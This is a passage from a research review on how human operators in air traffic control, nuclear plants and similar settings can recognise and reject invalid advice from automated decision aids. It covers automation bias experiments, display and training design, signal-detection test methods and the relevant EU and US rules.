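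A fifth of the people who ordered the wrong repair had opened all the readings they needed to prove the diagnosis false. They may have forgotten a reading after it disappeared, misunderstood it, or trusted the aid over it. A display could help with the first two problems by keeping the measured value next to the value that the diagnosis predicts.

In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, the aid gave false diagnoses during training instead of missing faults. This had the opposite effect. Students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than a group that had only received a warning, but they didn't monitor the system any more closely while the aid was silent. Researchers who study simple alarms similarly distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, assuming all is well when it doesn't. They still disagree about how independent the two are.

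Giving operators a larger share of the work may not keep them from accepting advice unchecked either. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) compared three aids that automated a supervisory task to different degrees, and found complacency and automation bias with all of them.

### When the advice should arrive

An operator who sees a recommendation before thinking about the problem is likely to start from it and look for objections. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) explains why this is risky. A planning tool often has an incomplete model of the world, which makes it "brittle" in situations that nobody anticipated. The operator then has to supply the missing consideration, but may be less likely to think of it with a finished plan already on the screen.

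In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested different ways of timing support with 32 professional airline pilots in a flight simulator. Each pilot had to choose another airport in three situations, using one of four versions of a tablet program. After an emergency occurred, the simplest version showed a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways and distance. The second also recommended up to three of them. The third gave continuous support, marking possible problems at each airport in yellow or red throughout the flight, but never recommended one. The fourth gave continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

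The most revealing situation was a flight from Egypt to Hamburg. About an hour before landing, a power cut closed Hamburg airport and the program recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But the program had no information about other flights to Hamburg, which would also divert to Hanover and could fill it up, as had happened in the real incident behind the scenario. The researchers counted a decision as over-reliance if the pilot chose Hanover without considering this traffic. The table also shows how much faster pilots decided in another situation, an engine failure after leaving Geneva.

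| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Time saved after the engine failure, compared with the airport table alone |
|---|---|---|
| Airport table alone | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Continuous support, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Only the group with recommendations alone relied on the program significantly more than the group with the plain table (one-sided p = 0.02). Even this effect is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly less risk to 39 times as much. The combined version looks promising because only three of its eight pilots relied on the program, compared with six in the group with recommendations alone, but the p-value for that difference is about 0.3. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that continuous support protects pilots from a bad recommendation.

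The pilots' comments offer some support for the idea that the order matters. Three pilots in the recommendations group ignored the program's suggestions and thought of their own options. Two of them considered the traffic at Hanover, which nobody else in the group did.

Recommendations did not clearly save time. They were no faster than continuous support in the engine failure, and when pilots had plenty of time after Hamburg closed, no version made a significant difference. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.073). Many of them had already picked Casablanca as their emergency destination, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Those who had not prepared had to check the recommendation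 first.

Continuous support can introduce its own bias. The program marked slightly wet runways in red at some airports, including Berlin, which was a good alternative to Hanover. Pilots considered the runways safe, but many found the red marks hard to ignore. One pilot reported looking at Hanover partly because of them. Marking one airport in red in effect recommends another, so designers have to set warning thresholds as carefully as they would choose a recommendation.

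Another approach is to ask for the operator's own judgement before showing the advice. According to the research that Zhang and colleagues review, this reduces over-reliance, but users dislike it and get no help while they are deciding. Some of the pilots still suggested it themselves. One compared it to a captain who asks for the first officer's opinion before giving their own, so that the first officer doesn't simply agree.

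A controller with thirty seconds to act may not have time to work out a complete solution before seeing the advice. Making a small part of the judgement first might be enough. In an experiment with 30 maritime students, one program required them to enter the symptoms of a fault before it gave advice, while another recommended an action immediately. Both gave the same advice, but students took more wrong actions with the second program. Similarly, an air traffic program could require the controller to click the aircraft that makes a turn necessary before it shows the recommended turn.

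With a critiquing program, such as Guerlain and colleagues' system for blood-bank work (1999), the operator makes the plan and the computer comments only when it finds a problem. In air traffic control, a critic might respond to a planned turn by highlighting a third aircraft that the controller had overlooked. This leaves the controller's reasoning intact and avoids needless interruptions. However, the controller may treat silence as approval. If the program has a false position for the third aircraft, it will give no warning, and the controller may commit an omission error. A critic should therefore show which constraints it has checked even when it finds nothing wrong.

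Letting operators change the program's criteria can also falsely reassure them. A few pilots in Zhang and colleagues' experiment relaxed or removed criteria to see whether the program would then recommend the airport they preferred. When it did, they took the recommendation as confirmation, although their own changes had produced it. Such editing helps operators find out why the program rejected an option, but it is not independent evidence that the option is good.

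### Does transparency help people reject bad advice?

A useful explanation should make operators more likely to accept valid advice and to reject invalid advice. If it only changes how much they trust the machine, they will accept more of both kinds of advice or less of both. An average acceptance rate may not show which of these effects the explanation had.

The evidence on transparency is mixed. According to Zou and Borst, experiments on planning missions for several uncrewed vehicles suggest that transparency improves performance (e.g. Mercado et al., 2016; Bhaskara et al., 2021). The air traffic and ship-simulator experiments described earlier were less encouraging.

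Zhang and colleagues also describe a mixed record for AI advisers in general. Explanations can lead even experts to trust advice blindly. Displaying a model's confidence has improved people's reliance on it more consistently, but this requires the confidence to match the model's accuracy, and a model can report high confidence when it is wrong.

Their own experiment suggests one reason explanations fail. The program that recommended Hanover was fairly transparent, showing its criteria at the top of each column and marking every airport that missed or barely met one. The researchers had also told the pilots that the program used only the data in the table. Six of the eight pilots who received only recommendations still chose Hanover without thinking about traffic. They could see how well Hanover met the criteria, but nothing on the screen prompted them to think of a missing criterion.

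The questions that pilots asked afterwards suggest the same conclusion. Only three pilots asked why the program had made a particular recommendation, while 17 asked exactly what its evaluations included. For example, they asked whether the time to an airport covered the approach, or whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. A display could state what each number includes beside it, and list "traffic at the airport: not considered" directly under the recommendation. This might work better than a general warning before the flight, but the experiment did not test it.

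### Advice in the controller's own style

Strategic conformance is a match between the adviser's way of solving problems and the operator's. The European project MAHALO studied strategic conformance and transparency in air traffic control. According to Zou and Borst, it used three displays. The simplest showed the recommended heading and speed as a line. Another added a solution space diagram, and the most detailed also added text giving the program's purpose and its target for the closest approach. Controllers accepted personalised advice more readily than transparent advice, and the results suggested that more personalisation might reduce the need for transparency.

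Such a result shows what controllers are willing to follow, which is different from how well they judge it. Suppose a program gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are valid and 10 are not. Controllers might respond to two versions of it as follows:

| | Matched to the controller's style | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Valid advice accepted | 88 of 90 | 84 of 90 |
| Invalid advice accepted | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
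| Total accepted | 97 | 87 |
| Correct decisions | 89 | 91 |

These hypothetical numbers show that the version with the higher acceptance rate can lead to worse decisions. The difference of two decisions in a hundred would matter far more if accepting an invalid recommendation could cause a collision, while rejecting a valid one only made the flight slightly longer.

Advice that matches a controller's usual style can still be based on a wrong aircraft position. So although personalisation may make transparency less necessary for getting controllers to accept advice, they still need evidence that could reveal a fault.

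A program can both recommend the controller's usual kind of turn and show the constraints around it. The controller can then use the time saved by recognising the solution to check the data.

### Training people to check

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The experiments with the spacecraft simulator suggest that training can still reduce it if people experience failures instead of only hearing about them. Everyone in the 2008 experiment was warned, but 80% of those who received only the warning overlooked the first fault that the aid missed.

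If an adviser is wrong once in a hundred times, a trainee who practises on ten faults has only about a 10% chance of seeing it fail. Instructors therefore have to plant failures of several kinds, because students who had encountered missed faults were no better at catching a false diagnosis. It would make sense to add outdated data and actions that the equipment can't carry out, although the experiments covered only missed faults and false diagnoses.

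Too many failures in training could teach people to distrust all advice. In Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation*, groups worked with an aid for different lengths of time before it failed, and for some it was the second failure. The researchers found that failures affected people more strongly than good experiences did. Bahner and colleagues counted overlooked faults and wrong repairs, but did not report how often students rejected a correct diagnosis. A training course should measure this, and include sound advice that looks strange at first. It should also test people again after some months, because the students in the 2008 experiment trained and were tested in a single four-hour session.

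Training can also aim at how people reason about the process. Borst, Visser and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, taught 16 aerospace students at Delft to detect and resolve conflicts on a radar screen. All learned five rules of thumb, such as turning the slower of two crossing aircraft behind the faster one. Half also practised with a solution space diagram, which makes the reason for such a rule visible by showing, for example, how much more room there is behind the faster aircraft than in front of it.

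On the second day, after a short recap, the researchers took the diagram away. Both groups practised with the plain radar screen and then handled five test scenes of 90 seconds each. Every scene contained a third aircraft, and in two of them the usual rule no longer gave the best solution. The researchers excluded one student from each group because those two behaved very differently from the others, which left seven in each group.

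The two groups did not differ significantly in how accurately or quickly they recognised and resolved conflicts. In one scene where the usual rule failed, three of the seven students who had trained without the diagram chose the wrong aircraft to turn, compared with one of the seven who had trained with it. With so few people, this difference could easily be chance. But in four of the five scenes, the students who had trained with the diagram added significantly less distance to the flights.

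The two groups also reasoned differently. The students had to think aloud, and two evaluators classified what they said without knowing who had used the diagram. Students who had trained with the diagram weighed possible solutions against the goals of the task in 11 of 35 cases, compared with 4 of 35 in the other group. The researchers acknowledge that the classification depended on how clearly the students expressed themselves, and that no separate analyst tested the reliability of the classification.

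The students were solving conflicts themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have caught a bad recommendation. But much of checking advice is weighing a solution against several goals, and a student who considers the third aircraft before choosing a turn may also consider it before accepting one. Weighing several goals can also take longer. Students who had trained with the diagram tended to respond more slowly, but the difference was not significant, and the researchers could not rule out that some of them were confused by the diagram's removal. The researchers thought only a longer study could show whether the effect lasts.

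## Testing whether operators can tell valid advice from invalid

To find out whether a display helps operators accept valid advice and reject invalid advice, researchers have to show them both kinds and know which is which. Few experiments on ecological displays have done this.

### Planning the test

Participants should be people who do the job. Students are easier to recruit, but they lack the experience that helps controllers notice an odd turn and the habits that lead them to approve a familiar one. Even licensed controllers will need practice, because someone with decades of experience may never have judged a machine's advice. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that controllers' present tools predict conflicts but don't suggest what to do about them.

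The invalid recommendations should cover every kind of fault that matters in the domain, including faults in the data, the model, the goal, the timing and the equipment. Researchers should also report the detection rate for each kind separately, because operators who catch 80% of the faults across five equally common kinds may be catching all the faults of four kinds and none of the fifth.

A test should pair each invalid recommendation with a valid one that looks like it. In the earlier example with three aircraft, turning A to the right is unsafe when C is 14 nautical miles behind B, but valid when C is 21.5 miles behind. The test can include both versions, with the map rotated and the call signs changed. Without such pairs, participants may learn to reject a whole type of advice, a strategy that would have worked in the Delft experiment.

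Advice should arrive at normal speed while operators are busy with other work, and they should have the same time limit as in service. One group should use the existing display. Ideally, another group should work without advice, to show whether receiving and checking advice improves operators' performance.

The rarity of invalid advice is the hardest condition to reproduce in a test. If one recommendation in a hundred is invalid, a test with 40 invalid ones needs 4,000 recommendations, which takes more than 33 hours at thirty seconds each. Researchers therefore have to make faults more common, but people who have just met several faults look harder for the next one. In the spacecraft experiment, 80% of the students who had only received a warning overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, and 22% overlooked the second.

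A test can have two parts. Operators first work through a long run of valid advice followed by one invalid recommendation, which shows how they respond to invalid advice they don't expect. They then judge a block in which half the advice is invalid, which gives researchers enough decisions to compare displays. Averaging the results of the two parts would hide the effect of surprise.

### Detection, diagnosis, decision and outcome

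| Measure | What it shows | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the operator noticed that something was wrong | A question straight after the decision |
| Diagnosis | Whether the operator found the cause | The operator names the false reading, wrong assumption or missing goal |
| Decision | Whether the operator accepted, rejected, replaced or postponed the advice | The simulator's log |
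| Outcome | What happened to the process | Closest approach, highest temperature or another physical result |

An operator can do well on one measure and badly on another. In the cooling example, the program recommended starting pump B because the flow meter and pressure gauge had lost power, although pump A was running normally. Suppose an operator notices that the vessel isn't warming up, wrongly blames the thermometer, and starts pump B to be safe. The operator has detected a problem, misdiagnosed it and accepted invalid advice, yet the vessel stays cool. If the test recorded only the temperature, this would count as a success, even though starting pump B has left the second vessel without its reserve pump.

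Researchers should ask operators about their doubts after every recommendation, because asking only after invalid ones would reveal which ones are invalid. They should also keep the simulation running after a rejection, since the operator's own solution may be no safer than the advice.

Trust ratings are easy to collect, but they don't measure whether operators can tell valid advice from invalid. An operator who gives a program 80 out of 100 may be right that it usually works well and still be unable to tell when it doesn't. Ratings of individual recommendations are more informative if they are lower for the invalid ones, but operators may still accept advice they rated poorly, as they did at Delft to gain control of an aircraft.

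An operator's overall acceptance rate also doesn't show whether they can tell valid advice from invalid. If half the advice is invalid, an operator who checks carefully may accept about half of it. Someone who tosses a coin would also accept about half, but would accept valid and invalid advice equally often.

### Separating sensitivity from suspicion

Signal detection theory separates how well people distinguish two things from how readily they choose one answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to language models acting as overseers, which accept or reject a recommendation. Its results may not hold for people, but the same measures apply to them.

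The theory assumes that every recommendation gives the operator some impression that it is wrong. This impression varies from case to case and is stronger on average for invalid advice. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, describes how strong the impression must be before the operator rejects the advice. If H is the share of invalid recommendations that operators reject and F the share of valid ones they reject, then

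d′ = z(H) − z(F),  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.9) is 1.28.

Suppose researchers test two displays, each with 40 invalid and 40 valid recommendations:

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid advice rejected | 30 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Valid advice rejected | 10 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
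| Total accepted | 40 of 80 | 24 of 80 |
| Correct decisions | 60 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | −0.64 |

Operators were no better at telling invalid advice from valid with display B than with display A. They caught six more invalid recommendations with B because they rejected more advice overall, including valid advice. If operators with display A became suspicious enough to also reject half of the valid advice, the theory predicts that they would catch 91% of the invalid advice, about the same as with B. Telling operators to be more careful might have that effect without a new display.

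This test also does not show that A is better. Even if all 80 decisions with display A were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its d′ would run from about 0.75 to 1.95, and B's d′ is well within that range. The shift in the criterion is clearer, at nearly three times its standard error.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises evaluations that report only accuracy and agreement with the machine, because a design can change how much evidence people require without changing either measure. It reports that people required about as much evidence with hypothesis-driven support, which helps them weigh possible answers instead of recommending one, as they did without AI.

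In a small test, an operator may reject every invalid recommendation. The rejection rate is then 1, and z(1) is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a standard correction, replacing a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n and a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of trials. With this correction, a flawless operator gets a d′ of 2.3 after four recommendations of each kind and 4.5 after 40, so researchers should compare displays using the same number of trials.

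### When invalid advice is rare

Half the advice in this test was invalid. Suppose that in service only one recommendation in a hundred is, and that operators keep rejecting each kind at the same rates:

| Out of 10,000 recommendations | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid advice rejected | 75 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Valid advice rejected | 2,475 of 9,900 | 4,950 of 9,900 |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 2.9% | 1.8% |

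About 3% of operators' rejections with display A are correct. With display B, operators reject 15 more invalid recommendations but also 2,475 more valid ones, or 165 for each additional invalid one. Display B is therefore better than display A only if accepting an invalid recommendation does more than 165 times as much harm as rejecting a valid one.

Accepting invalid advice may well be worse than rejecting valid advice when a program suggests shortcuts to aircraft. If a controller rejects a valid shortcut, the aircraft stays on a safe route and flies for perhaps a minute longer. Accepting a shortcut through a thunderstorm could injure people. Frequent needless rejections are therefore tolerable here, though an airline might question paying for a program whose advice controllers reject half the time.

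In the cooling example, a needless rejection is also dangerous. If pump A has stopped and the operator rejects the advice to start pump B, the vessel will overheat unless the operator finds another remedy in time. If rejecting valid advice and accepting invalid advice did equal harm, operators would do better to accept all advice. They would make 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, compared with 2,500 when they use display A.

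*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes how to calculate the best criterion from how rare a signal is, how sensitive the person is to it, and how serious each kind of mistake is. If both mistakes are equally serious and 1% of recommendations are invalid, an operator should reject advice only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely to come from invalid advice as from valid advice. An operator with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.35 who followed this rule would catch fewer than 1% of the invalid recommendations, so the human check would add almost nothing.

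Operators need better evidence in such cases, and telling them to be more or less suspicious will not provide it. To catch 75% of the invalid advice while keeping at least half of all rejections correct, they would have to reject no more than about 0.8% of the valid advice. This would require a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.1.

A second check can greatly increase the share of rejections that are correct. Suppose operators with display A consult an independent sensor whenever they doubt the advice. If this check confirms 95% of the real faults and wrongly confirms 2% of the false suspicions, about 71 correct rejections and 50 needless ones remain, so 59% of rejections are correct. These figures apply only if the sensor doesn't share the fault and operators have time to read it.

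The best criterion also depends on how good the operator is without the machine. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who have to distinguish correct from incorrect AI advice. A neutral criterion works best when person and machine are about equally accurate. If the machine is more accurate, a tendency to accept its advice improves results, but the same tendency can make them worse if the person is more accurate. (In that model a negative c means a tendency to accept, the opposite of the convention used above.)

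None of these figures predicts exactly what operators will do in service. Operators who rarely see invalid advice will probably become less willing to reject any advice, so they would make fewer needless rejections but also catch fewer faults. Researchers can estimate this change from the long opening run.

### How many operators a test needs

Suppose operators correctly diagnose a fault 50% of the time with the existing display, and a designer hopes to raise this to 75%. The usual formula for comparing two groups gives the number of people needed in each:

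n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.75 and p̄ is their average, 0.625. The 1.96 is the critical value for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning the test will find a real improvement of this size four times out of five. The result is 57.7, so each group needs 58 people, each diagnosing one fault.

A test with eight people per group, like the one at Delft, would have less than a one in five chance of detecting this improvement. Detecting a smaller improvement, such as a rise from 50% to 60%, would require 388 people per group.

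Researchers can reduce these numbers by giving each person several faults, but ten faults for one person are not worth as much as one fault for each of ten people. Someone who diagnoses the first correctly is more likely to diagnose the next. If ρ is the correlation between two results from the same person and m is the number of faults each person sees, the number needed per group is roughly

58 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m.

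| Faults per person | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| 8 | 8 | 23 | 58 |
| 20 | 3 | 20 | 58 |

With a correlation of 0.3, giving each person eight faults instead of one reduces the number of people needed per group by 35, but going from eight to twenty reduces it by only three more. The analysis also has to account for who gave each answer. Otherwise it will treat eight people with eight faults each as 64 independent people, and chance differences between a few individuals may look like an effect of the display.

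Having every participant use both displays removes much of the variation between people from the comparison and can further reduce the number of participants needed. However, someone who discovers a lagging position report with one display will look for it with the other. Half the participants should therefore start with each display, and researchers should check whether the order affected the results.

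None of this helps with the response to an unexpected fault, because each person can be surprised only once. That part of the test still needs 58 licensed operators per group, or 116 in all, to show the improvement described here. The Maastricht prototype had fifteen. Several control centres could share one test. If they can't, researchers should report the confidence interval, which will be wide, and not treat a non-significant result as proof that two displays are equal.

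### Examining air traffic agents like trainees

Carvell and colleagues, from the British air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the agents Hawk and Falcon against the standards for trainee controllers. Their framework, Machine Basic Training, adapts the practical part of a five-month course that NATS gives all new trainees. The course follows requirements from the British regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority.

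The agents could practise on about 30 exercises of increasing difficulty, but the examination exercises stayed hidden, as they do for human trainees. Each agent controlled simulated traffic in three 30-minute runs. Instructors watched, graded each competency on a four-point scale and recorded their reasons. A certified assessor then read all the reports and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. An agent had to be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

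| Agent and date of test | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Nothing | All four competencies |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Neither agent passed. Between the two rounds, the developers used the instructors' comments to make Hawk detect conflicts earlier and meet its exit heights. In the second round, Hawk failed only on safety.

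A test of advice that counted only the times aircraft came closer than the rules allow would label some unsafe instructions valid. Falcon never let this happen, but in several situations it had not ensured that the aircraft would stay apart. Trainees learn to give instructions that remain safe even if no others follow, so that a slow pilot or a change in the wind does not cause a conflict. In one assessment of Hawk, the instructors noted an unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation, although the aircraft stayed far enough apart throughout.

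Experts don't always agree on such labels. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some performed by trainees and others by agents. The average rank correlation between their grades was 0.59, where 1 would mean complete agreement. Agreement was far above chance and about as high for agents as for trainees, but it was incomplete, so anyone testing advice should have several experts judge each recommendation and set aside any they disagree on.

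The agents controlled the traffic alone, and the researchers left out human factors for now, so the framework does not test whether operators can check an agent's advice. The instructors showed that experts can find faults in an agent's work when they watch for half an hour and write a report, but a controller with thirty seconds and other aircraft to handle has a different task.

The instructors' reports could still supply material for a test of that task. Researchers could stop a recording just before each instruction that the instructors criticised and present that instruction to other controllers as a recommendation. They could mix in sound instructions from the same runs. Because an agent actually made these errors, they would be more convincing than errors a researcher invents.

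### What the rules require

The main rules and guidance for these fields do not set a rate at which operators must catch wrong advice. US nuclear guidance comes closest to requiring evidence that operators can do this, because it calls for tests with crews and failed equipment. European law requires designers to make effective oversight possible, but does not prescribe a test of it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that the Act also requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. An on-screen warning might satisfy that duty, but warnings alone did little for the students in the spacecraft experiment. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems for compliance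 with such requirements. An authority could therefore reasonably ask for results from tests with operators, though neither article specifies the participants, faults or pass mark.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

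The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. Its introductory text excludes systems intended solely to assist users or optimise performance, so the provider of a system that advises grid operators might argue that the system only assists them. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which may cover a system whose advice could lead an operator to overload a line.

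Article 14 applies to air traffic control indirectly, because the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules for AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which is preparing the details, proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 that respond to those requirements. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply those specifications to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also took comments until 12 August 2026 on a new issue of its Concept Paper, which is guidance and not law.

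In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and whether the validation evidence covers both. Applicants could answer directly with a test that includes invalid advice, but the paper does not demand one.

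According to the same paper, tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need formal qualification, the process of showing that a tool is reliable enough for its use. The paper does not specify whether an operator's check counts as verification. If a company claimed that it did, the authority would need to know how often the check works. Operators with display A miss a quarter of the invalid advice, so their checks fall short of full verification.

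The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes two guides for its staff to use when reviewing control rooms. One of them, NUREG-0700, covers the design of displays, alarms, controls and computerised operator support. Reviewers can use it to judge whether a screen is legible and consistent, but an operator may still be unable to recognise bad advice on a screen that meets such guidelines.

NUREG-0711 covers the whole human factors programme, including a final validation of the complete control room. Under its 2012 edition, the applicant should run realistic scenarios on a simulator with crews who are representative of the plant's operators, and exclude people who helped with the design. The scenarios should include failures of instruments and displays. The applicant should define acceptance criteria beforehand and measure the plant's response and the crew's task performance, situation awareness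 and workload.

A false recommendation would fit among those failures, but the guide does not require applicants to test crews with matched valid and invalid advice, or to count separately how often crews reject valid advice. An applicant could therefore pass after its crews handled a few failures well, without learning whether they recognised bad advice or had become suspicious of all advice. Both documents are guidance, so an applicant may also propose another way to show that its control room is safe.
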